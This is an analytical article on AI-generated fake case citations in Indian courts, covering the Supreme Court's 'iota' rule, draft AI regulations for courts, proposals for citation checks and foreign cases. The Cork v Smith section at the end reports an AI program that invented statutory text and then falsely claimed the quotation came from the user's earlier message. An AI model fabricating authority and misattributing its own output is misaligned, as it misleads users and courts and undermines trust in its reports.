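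| The bank's officer had no authority to file | A broad power of attorney, "likely" to cover it | Two specific clauses of that power of attorney |

Goel and Gulati cited no case for the rule about pursuing several companies at once. They answered the other five objections mainly from documents the bank had filed. By their reasoning, the 2024 order reached the right result, but it relied on fake cases for points that a closer reading of the guarantee and the power of attorney would have supported.

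### Two earlier tax cases

The Bengaluru bench of the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal had already made the same mistake in December 2024, when its order in *Buckeye Trust v. Principal Commissioner of Income Tax* relied on nonexistent judgments. The bench soon recalled the order and listed the appeal for a fresh hearing, so the parties did not have to go to a higher court.

In October 2025 the Bombay High Court quashed a tax assessment in *KMG Wires v. National Faceless Assessment Centre*. The tax officer had cited three rulings that did not exist and had overlooked a reply from one of the company's suppliers. The High Court could have set the assessment aside for the overlooked reply alone, so it did not need a special rule about fake citations to decide the case.

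The Essel order is older than both, although its fake citations became known much later. Other orders from 2024 may contain fake citations that nobody has looked for.

### What "no decision" means

In paragraph 7 of *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, Narasimha and Aradhe said that a decision relying on fake AI-generated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law". A higher court must set it aside even if only "an iota" of such material entered the decision-making, whether it affected the decision directly or indirectly. In paragraph 17 they applied this to courts and to any "adjudicating authority", a phrase broad enough to cover many officials who decide disputes.

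Taken literally, "no decision" means a nullity, an order with no legal effect from the start. The Supreme Court held in *Kiran Singh v. Chaman Paswan* (1954) that a party can object to an order made without jurisdiction whenever someone tries to enforce it. If a fake citation had the same effect, a debtor could ignore an order for years and object to the citation only when the creditor tried to enforce the order.

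The judges probably did not mean that everyone could ignore such decisions, because they wrote that the decisions "are to be set aside", which would then be unnecessary. In *State of Punjab v. Gurdev Singh* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a person who calls an order void must still ask a court, within the time limit, to declare it void. A decision containing a fake citation therefore most likely binds the parties until a higher court sets it aside.

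The July judgment leaves some hard cases unresolved. Suppose nobody appeals an insolvency order, a buyer acquires the company's factory, and three years later a former director finds a fake citation in the order. The judgment gives no guidance on whether the director is too late to challenge the order or whether the buyer can keep the factory.

It is also uncertain how much of the rule binds other courts. The judges had six fakes before them, one on each main objection, and could have set the orders aside on a much narrower ground. The "iota" passage goes beyond those facts, so a High Court faced with a single unimportant fake could treat it as *obiter*. Few High Courts would be eager to do so, given how emphatic the judges were. The Andhra Pradesh High Court's rule, which depends on whether the law was correct, is very hard to reconcile with the July judgment, though the appeal from its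 decision appears to be still pending.

The judges declared zero tolerance for any judge who cites, refers to or relies on fake material. Read literally, that would include them, since their own judgment prints all six fakes in order to reject them. The rule makes more sense if it covers only judges who use fake material to support a decision.

### Why might one fake be enough?

The judges' main reason was the integrity of the process. A losing litigant is entitled to know the legal reason, and a tribunal that quotes a nonexistent ruling has not given one. The judges feared that people who routinely delegate their thinking to AI will lose the ability to tell right from wrong, and they wanted a human "in the loop at every stage". The Essel order illustrates the danger, because its fake passages fit the tribunal's needs so closely that someone may have started with a conclusion and asked a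 program to support it.

They were also concerned about trust. Courts borrow from each other's judgments, so a fake citation in one order can spread, as it did from the NCLT to the NCLAT. An opponent will want to discredit a fake case that an advocate cites, but if a judge adds one while writing the order after the hearing, nobody can challenge it until the appeal.

The judges compared fake precedents to methyl isocyanate because both are invisible until the damage is done. The gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal in 1984 and killed thousands of people. The comparison is overwrought, but it has a serious argument about deterrence behind it. If courts detect only a small share of fakes, a mild response to each one will not make many people careful.

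The judges only hint at a practical argument for a rule that ignores how much a citation influenced a judge, which is that nobody can reliably tell. The judge may have decided the point first and added the case afterwards, or may have changed their mind after reading it. Under such a rule, the higher court doesn't have to guess.

### What the rule costs

Essel lost again seven and a half weeks later, but it now has reasons that it can check and dispute. Nobody could be sure of the outcome until someone had decided the case without the fake cases, so the Supreme Court had good reason not to simply read clause 8 and uphold the result on 2 July, as the NCLAT had done. Goel and Gulati also considered Essel's arguments in much more detail, including two precedents on when a new contract replaces an old one and a third on when a changed loan releases the guarantor.

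This harmed the bank, although nobody had shown that it did anything wrong. The rule directly caused 53 days of delay. It would be unfair to blame it for the whole two years between the NCLT's orders, since Singh could have appealed anyway and the interim order of September 2025 came long before the July ruling. But the case would have ended if the Supreme Court had upheld the result. Instead, Essel could appeal to the NCLAT again, this time from the fresh order.

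A short deadline reduces this drawback only if the tribunal meets it. The Supreme Court could also have left the insolvency proceedings in place while the NCLT wrote a new order, at least if assets were at risk of disappearing, but it chose to maintain the status quo.

Setting aside a judgment is a poor deterrent because it embarrasses the judge but leaves the parties to bear the expense. A tribunal member who moves to another bench may not even have to rehear the case.

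The rule also gives every losing party a reason to search the judgment for one bad citation. This is partly good, because nobody else has as strong a motive to check, and the losing side exposed the fakes in both Supreme Court cases. But a party who spots a fake during the trial would do better to keep quiet and raise it only after losing. Worse, a party could plant a fake in its own submissions. If the judge adopted it and still ruled against that party, a literal reading of the rule would give that party a new hearing. Courts could prevent both abuses by refusing to help a party who supplied the fake or knew about it and kept quiet.

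Under ordinary appeal law, a court would also have asked whether the mistake mattered. Section 99 of the Code of Civil Procedure stops an appeal court from reversing a decree because of an error that affects neither the merits nor the court's jurisdiction. Similarly, India's evidence statute lets a decision stand despite wrongly admitted evidence if the remaining evidence justifies it. Narasimha and Aradhe discussed neither rule and cited no earlier case to support their own.

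Their wording resembles the law on fraud. In *S.P. Chengalvaraya Naidu v. Jagannath* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a judgment obtained by fraud on the court is a nullity. But fraud requires somebody to deceive the court, and no court found that the parties had done so in either case. The trial judge in Andhra Pradesh said she had acted in good faith.

A better comparison is a judge with money at stake in the case. The Supreme Court said in *Manak Lal v. Prem Chand* (1957) that any financial interest, however small, disqualifies a judge, and a higher court does not ask whether the decision was correct anyway. Some faults therefore justify a fresh hearing regardless of their effect. But a financial interest may affect everything the judge does, while a fake citation often supports one point that a higher court can separate from the rest. The comparison therefore justifies the rule far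 better for the Essel order, where fakes appeared throughout the reasoning, than for a judgment with one stray fake.

### Nine real authorities and one fake

Suppose a trial judge orders a builder to repay a loan and cites ten authorities, one of which AI invented. The builder's only real defence is that the lender sued too late.

The fake case might be one of five cited for the three-year limit on suits of this kind. Parliament set that limit by statute and the other four cases confirm it, so removing the fake doesn't change the reasoning. The judgment would survive under the Andhra Pradesh High Court's approach and under section 99. Under the "iota" rule it would be set aside, and the lender would have to wait for a new judgment with the same result.

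Now suppose that the nine real cases cover only points the builder never disputed, such as how contracts are made and how interest is calculated. The fake case is the only authority for holding that the builder's text message restarted the three years. Nine of the ten citations are still real, but nothing supports the finding that decided the case. The "iota" rule clearly gives the right result here. The High Court's approach is weaker because it would let an appeal court uphold the order if the proposition happened to be correct, even though the trial judge had no sound basis for believing it.

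The July judgment treats an invented passage in a real case the same way as an invented case, since two of the six Essel authorities were real cases with invented passages. A mistyped page number should not count as a fake, because the judge relied on a judgment that exists. Without that exception, the rule would endanger many judgments made in good faith, including the fresh Essel order, which reproduces the bank's reference to "(2015) 5 SCC 6/7".

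The rule could burden courts heavily if judges use AI often. Even a tool with a low error rate would put fake citations in many judgments if nobody checked, and courts with tens of millions of pending cases don't have time to rehear many of the affected cases.

A presumption would work better than either court's rule. The higher court would set the judgment aside unless the winning party showed that the judge's own written reasons supported the result without the fake case. The lender would keep the judgment in the first version of the loan case and lose it in the second. The Andhra Pradesh order would probably survive, because the judge correctly explained the law on commissioners' reports. The Essel order probably would not, because it gave no independent legal basis for the bank's right to pursue several companies and did not quote the most important clause.

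This would require higher courts to judge how much a fake citation mattered, which the "iota" rule avoids, but appeal judges routinely make such assessments. Deterrence would then have to come from discipline.

### Misconduct by a judge

A judge doesn't commit misconduct just by getting the law wrong. If every reversal led to an inquiry, trial judges would weigh the risk to their careers when deciding cases. The Supreme Court held in *Union of India v. K.K. Dhawan* (1993), which concerned a tax officer, that someone who decides cases can be disciplined for acting recklessly or to favour a party. The February statement that reliance on fake cases is "not an error" matters because it means such reliance isn't protected as a mere mistake of law.

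In July, however, the same two judges called an advocate's failure to verify citations "a misconduct" and a judge's reliance on a fake one "a serious lapse". They linked the two statements with "equally", so they may have meant the same thing by both terms, but a judge facing discipline would point out the difference.

The High Court controls discipline in the trial courts of its state under Article 235 of the Constitution. It can hold an inquiry, impose penalties short of dismissal, and recommend that the governor dismiss a judge. The central government appoints NCLT members and can remove them for misbehaviour after an inquiry. Removing a High Court or Supreme Court judge requires a vote of both houses of Parliament, so removal is a very unlikely response to a fake citation.

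No discipline has been publicly reported against the Andhra Pradesh judge or the two NCLT members who signed the 2024 order. The judge explained what had happened when the High Court asked, admitted her mistake and promised not to repeat it. Dismissal would be far too harsh for a first mistake with a new tool, and training and a formal warning would be more fitting. Kohli and Sinha have given no public explanation, and the July judgment doesn't indicate that anyone asked them for one. Different members heard the case in 2026, but tribunal benches change for many reasons, and there is no public evidence connecting this change to the fake citations.

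Narasimha and Aradhe wrote in July that accountability must have consequences, and ordered the Bar Council to specify penalties for advocates. They gave no similar direction to the High Courts or the central government, although in both of their cases the fake citations had apparently come from the people deciding the dispute.

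## Disclosure rules and the question of who should check

A month before the July ruling, a Supreme Court committee chaired by Justice Narasimha had published draft rules on AI that would cover judges and court staff as well as lawyers. One rule would require anyone filing a document prepared with AI to declare this to the court.

Disclosure means declaring that AI was used to draft a petition. It is different from verification, which means finding each cited judgment in an authoritative source and reading the passage relied on. An advocate can truthfully disclose that a chatbot drafted a petition and still file it with five invented cases. If another advocate uses the same chatbot, checks all 20 cited judgments and corrects the mistakes, the petition won't mislead the judge about the law, even if it doesn't mention AI.

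Disclosure can still help a court decide which filings to examine more closely. It can also settle whether AI produced a fake citation, which judges have mostly had to infer. But disclosure loses much of its value if almost everyone declares AI use. If 900 of every 1,000 petitions carried a declaration, a clerk who checked only those would skip just 100.

### The draft of 3 June 2026

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) contains 57 regulations. The court first invited comments until 20 June, then extended the deadline to 15 July in its *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), so the July ruling came while the consultation was still open.

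Most of the draft concerns the courts' own AI, including how they buy, test and audit it. According to Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*, lawyers may use AI for pleadings and evidence but must tell the court when they do. The committee evidently did not think lawyers should keep AI out of drafting, a view that Chief Justice Kant's February remarks could suggest.

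Regulation 3 defines hallucination as output that seems plausible but is false, misleading or unsupported by a source, and it expressly includes fabricated and misstated precedents. All three kinds of fake citation fit this definition, as does a wrong summary of a real case. But the provision on filings does not use the word "hallucination", which appears later only in provisions on officers' accountability, risk assessments and training.

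Under regulation 8, an officer who makes a decision with AI's help is solely accountable for it. The officer cannot use a hallucination as an excuse for "a palpably incorrect, illegal, or harmful decision". That prohibition might not have covered the Andhra Pradesh trial judge who cited four nonexistent authorities, because the High Court found that she had applied the law correctly.

Regulation 8 also treats AI output as advisory and requires "reasonable care" to verify it before use. The officer may skip verification by recording reasons in writing, and the draft sets no limit on those reasons. In *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India’s Draft Regulations*, published by the Alternative Law Forum, Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R want the regulations to specify limited grounds for skipping verification. The July ruling strengthens their argument, because a judge who recorded that there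 was no time to check, and then relied on an invented case, could comply with regulation 8 and still have the order set aside.

It is less clear whether the duty of reasonable care binds advocates. The main sentence covers AI output "used in any Court" by anyone, but the exceptions mention only officers and court tools. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* reads the draft as requiring diligence from everyone who uses AI, and criticizes it for giving little guidance on what reasonable care means. The narrower reading, which excludes advocates, is more natural because the rest of the regulation is about officers.

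Regulation 20 prohibits a judge from reaching a judgment or finding "solely on the basis of AI-generated information", and no authority may relax the ban. The tribunal's order against Essel Infraprojects would probably have complied with this rule, because the tribunal also relied on the guarantee and the bank's other documents. The "iota" rule in the July ruling is much stricter.

### What a person filing a document would have to do

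Under regulation 43(3), a party or lawyer who uses an AI tool to prepare or submit "any document, pleading, or evidence" must say so when they file, in a signed declaration or certificate that follows the Annexure I form. Under regulation 43(4), the court can then ask which system they used, how much it contributed and how they checked its output.

As worded, regulation 43(3) requires a person to declare only that they used AI. They have to say how they checked its output only if a judge asks. An advocate could therefore comply while filing a petition full of invented cases.

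Regulation 43(6) deals with that petition. If a document turns out to be false or inaccurate "by reason of its AI-generated character", the person who submitted it bears full responsibility and cannot blame the AI. The court may make whatever order it thinks fit. The regulation identifies who answers for an office draft more clearly than the July ruling does, because the advocate-on-record (AoR) submits the petition in the Supreme Court. It would also apply to litigants without lawyers, whom no bar council can discipline.

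But regulation 43(6) has the same weakness as the July ruling, because somebody must show that AI caused the falsehood. An advocate who honestly certified the use of AI would supply much of the evidence for this, while one who concealed it could deny having used AI. The draft specifies no penalty for leaving out the certificate, so an honest advocate might even be worse off.

Regulation 44 creates an AI Content Verification Authority to oversee the standards and tools for verifying material made by generative AI, which writes text or produces images. Most of the regulation's practical effect depends on the definition of generative AI in regulation 3. The second half of that definition prohibits anyone from filing such material without disclosing its origin and having it verified "through a designated centralised mechanism".

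In *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a submission from Jawaharlal Nehru University, Mishra, Narain and colleagues ask the committee to move this duty out of the definitions. The move matters because an advocate who read only regulation 43 would think a certificate was enough, when the definition would also require a central check of every AI-drafted petition. The draft doesn't specify whether that check would establish that AI wrote the text or that the text is true. Detecting AI writing wouldn't expose fake citations, since a petition can be written entirely by AI and still cite only real cases.

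### The missing form

The committee did not publish Annexure I, which contains the forms, with the draft. The copies on the websites of the Allahabad and Calcutta High Courts both end at regulation 57. The Chartered Accountants Association, Surat (2026), whose members represent taxpayers before tribunals, complained on 11 June that people were commenting "on a tollgate without having seen the toll". Mishra and colleagues asked the committee to publish the forms and invite comments again.

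The form could require a single tick, the name of a program, or a list of every authority with the name of the person who opened it. The list would make the certificate a record of verification. The accountants want check-boxes, which would be quicker to complete but easier to tick without checking anything.

The regulations are not in force, so advocates don't yet have to file a certificate under them. The Chief Justice of India would have to notify them in the Official Gazette for the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each High Court would have to do so for that court and those below it. There is no public report that any of them had done this by early December 2026. On 24 November, the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the regulations as a draft.

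### Spelling tools, searches, translations and ideas

The draft defines an AI tool as any software that uses AI for tasks connected with a "court process", which includes legal research, drafting and translation. General-purpose software is exempt unless it has embedded AI or depends on AI. Mishra and colleagues object that nearly all digital tools now contain some AI, so the exemption will be hard to apply. The table applies regulation 43(3) to four ordinary uses.

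| Use | Must the filer declare it, on a literal reading? | Would the declaration help the court? |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling tool | Only if it uses AI, as many now do | Hardly ever |
| AI search inside a legal database | Yes, because legal research is a court process | A little, if the lawyer relied on the program's summary |
| Machine translation | Yes | Yes, because the other side can compare it with the original |
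| Chatbot used only for ideas | Probably, if thinking about the argument counts as preparation | No, because the lawyer wrote every word |

The case for disclosure is strongest for translations. A wrong word in a translated witness statement can change its meaning, and a judge who doesn't read the original language can't easily notice. The draft already requires a human to verify the courts' own AI translations, so it would be odd to let lawyers file theirs without disclosing that they used AI.

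Disclosure is hardest to justify when a lawyer has used a chatbot for ideas. The duty in the definition of generative AI would not apply, because it covers only AI-generated material that is filed. Regulation 43(3) is wider and probably does apply. If a judge asked how the chatbot had helped, a full answer could reveal arguments the lawyer considered and dropped, or something the client said in confidence. The draft has no exception for confidential communications between lawyer and client.

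### Does the draft reach a lawyer's own chatbot?

The draft defines AI as a system "deployed for court processes" that learns from data and generates predictions or decisions. A company that offers a chatbot to the general public hasn't deployed it for court processes in any ordinary sense. Regulation 2 supports this objection, because it applies the rules to AI used in the functions of courts, and an advocate drafting a petition is not performing a court's function.

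The opposite reading is still more likely to prevail. Regulation 43(3) expressly covers AI used by a party or a lawyer, and it would apply to almost nothing if it covered only tools installed by courts. The definition of a court process also includes drafting and legal research. On this view, an advocate who uses a chatbot to write a petition is deploying it for a court process.

An advocate who may face a penalty shouldn't have to work this out from three definitions. The committee could fix the problem by adding a sentence to regulation 43 that applies it to any AI a filer uses, whoever supplied it.

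### The objections from lawyers

The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA), which represents the advocates who would sign most of the certificates in the Supreme Court, sent its comments to Narasimha, LiveLaw reported. It wants the committee to drop both the certificate and the court's power to ask about AI use, according to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*. It argues that advocates already answer personally for every filing, that routine disclosure is impractical, and that a declaration could prejudice the client or influence the judge.

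The first argument is right about responsibility but doesn't fully answer the case for disclosure, since a judge might still want to know where errors are likely. The worry about prejudice is reasonable. After the Chief Justice called AI drafting "absolutely uncalled for", an advocate might well hesitate to declare AI use on the first page of a petition in that court.

Instead of disclosure, SCAORA proposes adding a line to the certificate that already accompanies special leave petitions. The advocate would certify that they had personally verified every citation, precedent and statute. This rule is better than disclosure for preventing fake citations, because it requires the check that would find them. It would also cover an invented case copied from a website, and it wouldn't require a definition of AI. An AoR who had signed the certificate could not easily claim ignorance of the cases.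 According to Thyagarajan, the judges in *Deepak Raheja* thought the AoR there had claimed such ignorance.

The proposal is too narrow, though. It would not cover petitions filed directly in the Supreme Court under Article 32, such as Verma's, or compilations of judgments, such as the one in *Deepak Raheja*. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026) reported that this compilation led the court to speak of an "undesirable incident". The word "personally" is also a heavy requirement for an AoR who files petitions that other advocates drafted. A certificate that named whoever checked each authority would be easier to sign truthfully.

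The Surat accountants accept disclosure in principle but want a threshold, because "a certificate that accompanies everything certifies nothing". Filers would declare AI only if it generated the substance of a document. They would not have to mention using it for grammar, formatting, search, transcription or translation if they had verified the results. This is sensible except for translation, where the other side benefits from knowing that AI was used. Regulation 43(1) of the committee's own draft could serve as a model for the threshold, since it requires courts to tell the parties about AI only when it "materially assists" the work.

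The accountants also fear that court registries, which receive and examine filings, will send back documents with a missing or defective certificate. Supreme Court Observer raises the same concern about urgent cases, such as habeas corpus petitions, which ask a court to release someone from unlawful detention. Lawyers often prepare these within hours. The committee could let them file the certificate a few days later in such cases, so that a problem with it doesn't delay anyone's release.

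Mishra and colleagues question whether the committee has the legal power to make rules for every court. Article 145 of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court regulate its own procedure, with the President's approval. The High Courts have separate powers over their own procedure and the courts below them, and the draft doesn't identify any power that overrides those. The researchers recommend binding rules for the Supreme Court and model rules that High Courts and tribunals can adopt. The Week's *Supreme Court extends consultation on AI rules for courts* (2026) also sets out the argument for limiting the rules to the Supreme Court.

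Leaving adoption to the High Courts would respect their independence but produce uneven rules. The draft would have much the same effect, because it lets each chief justice choose when each provision starts. An advocate who practises in Mumbai and Hyderabad could need a certificate in one city but not the other.

### The case for the draft

Rohit Kumar Singh (2026) argues in *When AI enters courtroom, justice must remain human* that disclosure would make responsible use of AI normal. He would require disclosure only when AI had been used "materially", and would combine it with a record of each citation's case number, court, date and source. That combination answers the main objection to the draft, that a lawyer can disclose AI use without checking anything.

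Singh, however, blames lawyers for the Essel citations, even though the fakes there apparently came from the people deciding the case, as in the Andhra Pradesh order. A certificate from the lawyers would not have helped in either case. Regulation 43(3) also requires courts to declare their own AI use on a second form, Annexure II. This less-discussed requirement might have helped, because if the tribunal had declared its AI use, Essel's lawyers would have had a reason to look up the six authorities before the first appeal.

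The draft also has advantages over the existing law on filings. It explicitly empowers a district judge to ask about AI without accusing anyone of misconduct. It also prevents litigants and lawyers from using the machine's mistake as an excuse. The court could keep the regulations that provide these advantages, 43(4) and 43(6), even if it dropped the routine certificate.

Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R point out that the draft leaves the consequences of a violation mostly to the discretion of whoever applies it, whereas the July ruling at least treats an advocate's failure to verify as misconduct. They also warn that courts should not reduce their own burden by adding to that of litigants, some of whom cannot read and struggle with basic smartphone use. A litigant who got help from a chatbot at a neighbour's shop may not know there is anything to declare.

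### Kerala's narrower policy

The Kerala High Court adopted an AI policy for its district courts on 19 July 2025, almost a year before the draft. Law and Other Things calls it the first formal and binding policy of this kind from an Indian court. It covers judges, staff, interns and law clerks. They may not use AI to reach a finding or a judgment, and judges must check AI results against an official database. A breach can lead to discipline under the state's civil service rules.

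Under Kerala's policy, the trial judge in the Andhra Pradesh case would have broken a written rule with a known disciplinary procedure. The national draft lets an officer dispense with verification and sets no specific penalty for failing to verify. Kerala's policy also has a firmer legal basis, because a High Court supervises the district courts in its state.

Its main limitation is that it doesn't cover filings by lawyers and litigants, which are the larger source of fakes according to Law and Other Things. The same criticism applies to a white paper on AI that the Supreme Court's research centre issued in November 2025. The white paper tells judges and staff to verify AI-generated summaries and lists of precedents, but provides no way to enforce this.

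In April 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court went further than Kerala and barred judicial officers from using tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for legal research or writing judgments, according to The Week. A ban is simpler to understand than a duty to verify, but it is harder to enforce, because a judge can use a chatbot on a phone and nobody will know unless a mistake appears in the order. The ban also takes away help that a careful judge could use safely.

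### Fourteen minutes for a case

Advocates are the natural people to check citations first, but it is harder to decide who should catch what they miss. According to Chief Justice Kant, court staff already look up cited judgments before a case can proceed.

Most district courts appear to have no such check. According to Law and Other Things, a clerk usually stamps the filing and puts it in the case file, and nobody looks up the citations. It argues that the judge cannot check the citations either. A *Data and Policy* study of more than 1,700 district courts found a median workload of 4,270 cases per judge per year, which Law and Other Things converts to 14 to 17 minutes per case.

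That conversion is reasonable for a judge who sits for four to five hours on about 245 days a year. But Law and Other Things describes the result as the time per case "per hearing day", when it is the time available for each case in the whole year. A case that comes up five times a year would get about three minutes at each hearing. Actual times vary because many cases hardly move in a given year while others take days of evidence. Even so, fully checking one authority takes about 20 minutes, so a single citation could use up all the judge's time for the case for the year.

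Moving the work to the registry would cost less per hour but still require a large staff. Law and Other Things reports that 9.2 million cases had been filed through the courts' electronic portal by September 2025. If those filings had cited an average of two authorities each, and a clerk had spent six minutes checking each authority, the checks would have taken about 1.8 million hours, or roughly 1,000 years of full-time work for one clerk. The true total could be much smaller because many lower-court filings cite no cases, but courts short of judges are unlikely to have clerks to spare.

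Registry checks could also make advocates less careful, because they might treat an accepted filing as a verified one. The rules should make clear that acceptance by the registry is no defence. Regulation 43(6) comes close, but it rules out only the excuse that AI made the mistake.

### A check built into electronic filing

Law and Other Things proposes that the Bar Council of India require a verification certificate with every submission that cites cases, and that each citation come from an approved database, such as SCC Online, Manupatra or Indian Kanoon. It also proposes that the filing portal automatically search for each case and then compare the quoted passage with the text of the judgment. If either check failed, the portal would still accept the filing but show the judge a flag before the hearing.

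The two searches would catch all three kinds of fake citation if the lawyer quoted the passage directly. They would miss a wrong paraphrase, which has no exact words to compare. Law and Other Things points out that the check wouldn't need a language model, because looking up a reference and matching text are ordinary database tasks. It should therefore not invent cases of its own.

The draft already permits the use of AI to verify citations and check new filings for defects. The Supreme Court has also worked with the engineering institute IIT Madras on software that finds defects in electronic filings. A citation check could be added to that project.

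False alarms would be the main difficulty. Suppose advocates file 1,000 petitions with 20 citations each, and 2% of the citations are fake. That makes 400 fake citations and 19,600 real ones. If the software catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones, it will raise 360 correct alarms and 980 false ones. A petition whose 20 citations are all real will have a 64% chance of at least one flag. Because almost three in four alarms will be wrong, judges would soon learn to ignore them.

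If the software wrongly flagged only 1% of real citations, it would raise 196 false alarms, and most of its flags would be correct. Reaching that rate depends largely on how complete and clean the database is, as the test with two versions of a national registry showed.

The Bar Council half of the proposal is riskier, because a court would refuse a submission if an approved database did not contain the citation. This would exclude real judgments that are too obscure to be in the database. Flagging the citation would be much better than refusing the submission, and the advocate should see the flag first. Before the filing is final, the portal could let the advocate correct the number or upload a copy of the judgment. The judge would see only the flags that remained, and staff could check these instead of looking up every citation in every petition.

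SCC Online and Manupatra also charge for access, so a rule that relied on them would favour larger offices. The courts would do better to run the check themselves and offer it free to anyone, including litigants without lawyers and people who still file on paper. They already publish Supreme Court judgments, but the page numbers that lawyers usually cite belong to private law reports. The courts would need either a licence to match those numbers or a rule that lawyers add the court's own neutral citation. The tool would need only the citations and quotations, so the portal would not have to send a confidential petition to an outside company.

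As proposed, the portal would check only what lawyers and litigants file. Judges and tribunals could run the same software on their draft orders before signing them. Together, the two searches would have flagged all six fakes in the Essel order.

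## How courts abroad have treated the same fault

Lawyers in every country covered here must check what AI gives them before they file it. The courts differ more on how much fault justifies punishment and on what happens to a decision that relies on a fake citation.

### New York, 2023

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and the brief cited cases that nobody had read. According to *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), the leading English judgment on fake citations, the court and the airline's lawyers could not find seven of those cases. Judge Kevin Castel ordered the lawyer to produce the cases, and the lawyer filed extracts that ChatGPT had written.

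Castel had no objection to lawyers using a reliable AI tool, but held that they have a "gatekeeping role" and must make sure their filings are accurate. He imposed a $5,000 penalty, largely because the lawyers had stood by the cases after the court questioned them, which he treated as bad faith. He dismissed the claim itself because the passenger had sued too late, not because of the fake cases.

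### The English ladder of responses

Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey council in London to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not a priority. His barrister, Sarah Forey, was still in pupillage, the final stage of a barrister's training. She cited five cases that do not exist. The citation number she gave for one of them belongs to a judgment about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the council had to provide housing during a review, although the statute allows this but does not require it.

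The council's solicitor asked for copies of the cases. The law centre that had instructed Forey sent a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". By the time the case reached Justice Ritchie in April 2025, the council had housed Ayinde. Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake citations” to court* reports that Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, but still made the council pay reduced costs of £6,500.

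The case then went to Dame Victoria Sharp, the head of that division of the High Court, and Justice Johnson. Their judgment of 6 June 2025 sets out what an English court can do about a false citation, and when.

| Response | When the court can or should use it |
|---|---|
| Public criticism | Available in any case, but rarely enough alone |
| Wasted costs order, which makes the lawyer pay | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct that caused unnecessary costs |
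| Striking out a case | When the circumstances justify it, for example as an abuse of the court's process |
| Referral to the profession's regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court |
| Contempt of court, with up to two years in prison | The person knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true |
| Referral to the police | Reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, such as a deliberate attempt to pervert the course of justice |

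A court can impose a severe sanction without first trying a milder one. It considers how the false material came to be submitted, whether the lawyer explained it promptly and truthfully, how much time and money it wasted, and how it affected the case. The most severe sanctions predate chatbots. An English barrister was imprisoned for 12 months, and disbarred in 2008, for deliberately having another person put a fake authority before a court.

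Contempt in England requires more than negligence, and it must be proved to the criminal standard. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet*, decided in January 2025, two litigants without lawyers relied on an invented appeal judgment. Justice Kerr "somewhat reluctantly" decided against contempt proceedings because he doubted that any judge could be sure the litigants knew it was fake.

Forey denied using AI to research the law. Sharp and Johnson reasoned that either she had cited the fakes deliberately, or she had used AI and her signed denial was untrue. Either would be contempt, so they did not need to establish whether AI had produced the fakes. Their reasoning leaves out a third possibility, which Forey herself raised. She may have copied an AI summary from a search engine without realising what it was, in which case her denial would have been honest. The judges had no evidence of this, but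 it is no longer far-fetched, since a British crown prosecutor's fake case in 2026 reportedly came from such a summary.

The judges decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because Forey was very junior and her supervisors might also have been at fault. They sent her case to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, and warned that their leniency was "not a precedent".

The second case before them resembles *Deepak Raheja*, in which an Indian advocate-on-record blamed the clients for suspect citations. Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million. He did his own legal research, partly with AI, and his solicitor used it without checking. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One was attributed to Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the application. Sharp and Johnson reasoned that nobody trying to deceive her would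 have cited a fake ruling of her own, so they ruled out contempt. They still referred the solicitor to his regulator, and found it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research.

The English duty to check covers work a lawyer takes from a junior, a client or the internet. The judges told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make lawyers comply, because guidance alone had not worked. They would normally refer a lawyer to a regulator for a false citation from any source, while India's July ruling covers only AI-generated ones.

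Indian judges have defined fault more strictly, treating failure to verify citations as misconduct in itself, while the English judges left that finding to the regulators. But England has been tougher in practice, since both lawyers responsible for the fake citations in *Ayinde* were referred to a regulator. The Indian cases have led to rebukes but no publicly reported referral of an advocate to a bar council.

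### Cork v Smith

In a footnote to the July ruling, the Indian judges discussed an English case, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026). An insolvency practitioner was changing firms, and two others made a routine application to take over his cases. Their draft order would also have released him from liability for his work as a liquidator. Mullen describes asking the applicants' solicitors, Pinsent Masons, what power the court had to grant that release.

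A junior associate put the question to an AI program the firm was testing. The program produced a false text of rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules that expressly allowed the release. The real rule is about who may apply when the outgoing office-holder is an administrator. A partner and a senior associate approved a letter quoting the invented text without looking up the rule or knowing that AI was involved.

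The program's answers repeatedly included advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website, the last time nine minutes before the letter went out on 30 March 2026. When the associate asked where the quotation came from, the program's answer attributed it to the associate's earlier message. The associate had repeated the text in a request, but only after the program made it up. The associate then removed the quotation marks but left the text in italics after the words "which provides as follows".

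Mullen looked up the rule and asked the firm to explain. The associate went back to the program and eventually pasted in the whole of rule 12.37. The program then produced a draft admitting that the quoted words did not exist and withdrawing the claim. The associate rejected an apology in a later draft and asked the program to explain why the rule had been relevant. The senior associate, who had been told the wording was a summary, wanted the letter to explain how the summary had been reached and to apologise for the confusion. The firm's second letter therefore described the invented text as a "summary conclusion" drawn from several provisions, which was untrue.

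The software wrote the misleading explanation, but it had also produced an honest draft, and the lawyers steered it away from that draft. The finding that there was no intention to mislead covered only the partner and the senior associate, whose negligence was not enough for contempt. The Supreme Court of India oversimplifies both points in its footnote, which attributes the explanation to the software and says that the judge decided against contempt proceedings because there was no deliberate dishonesty.

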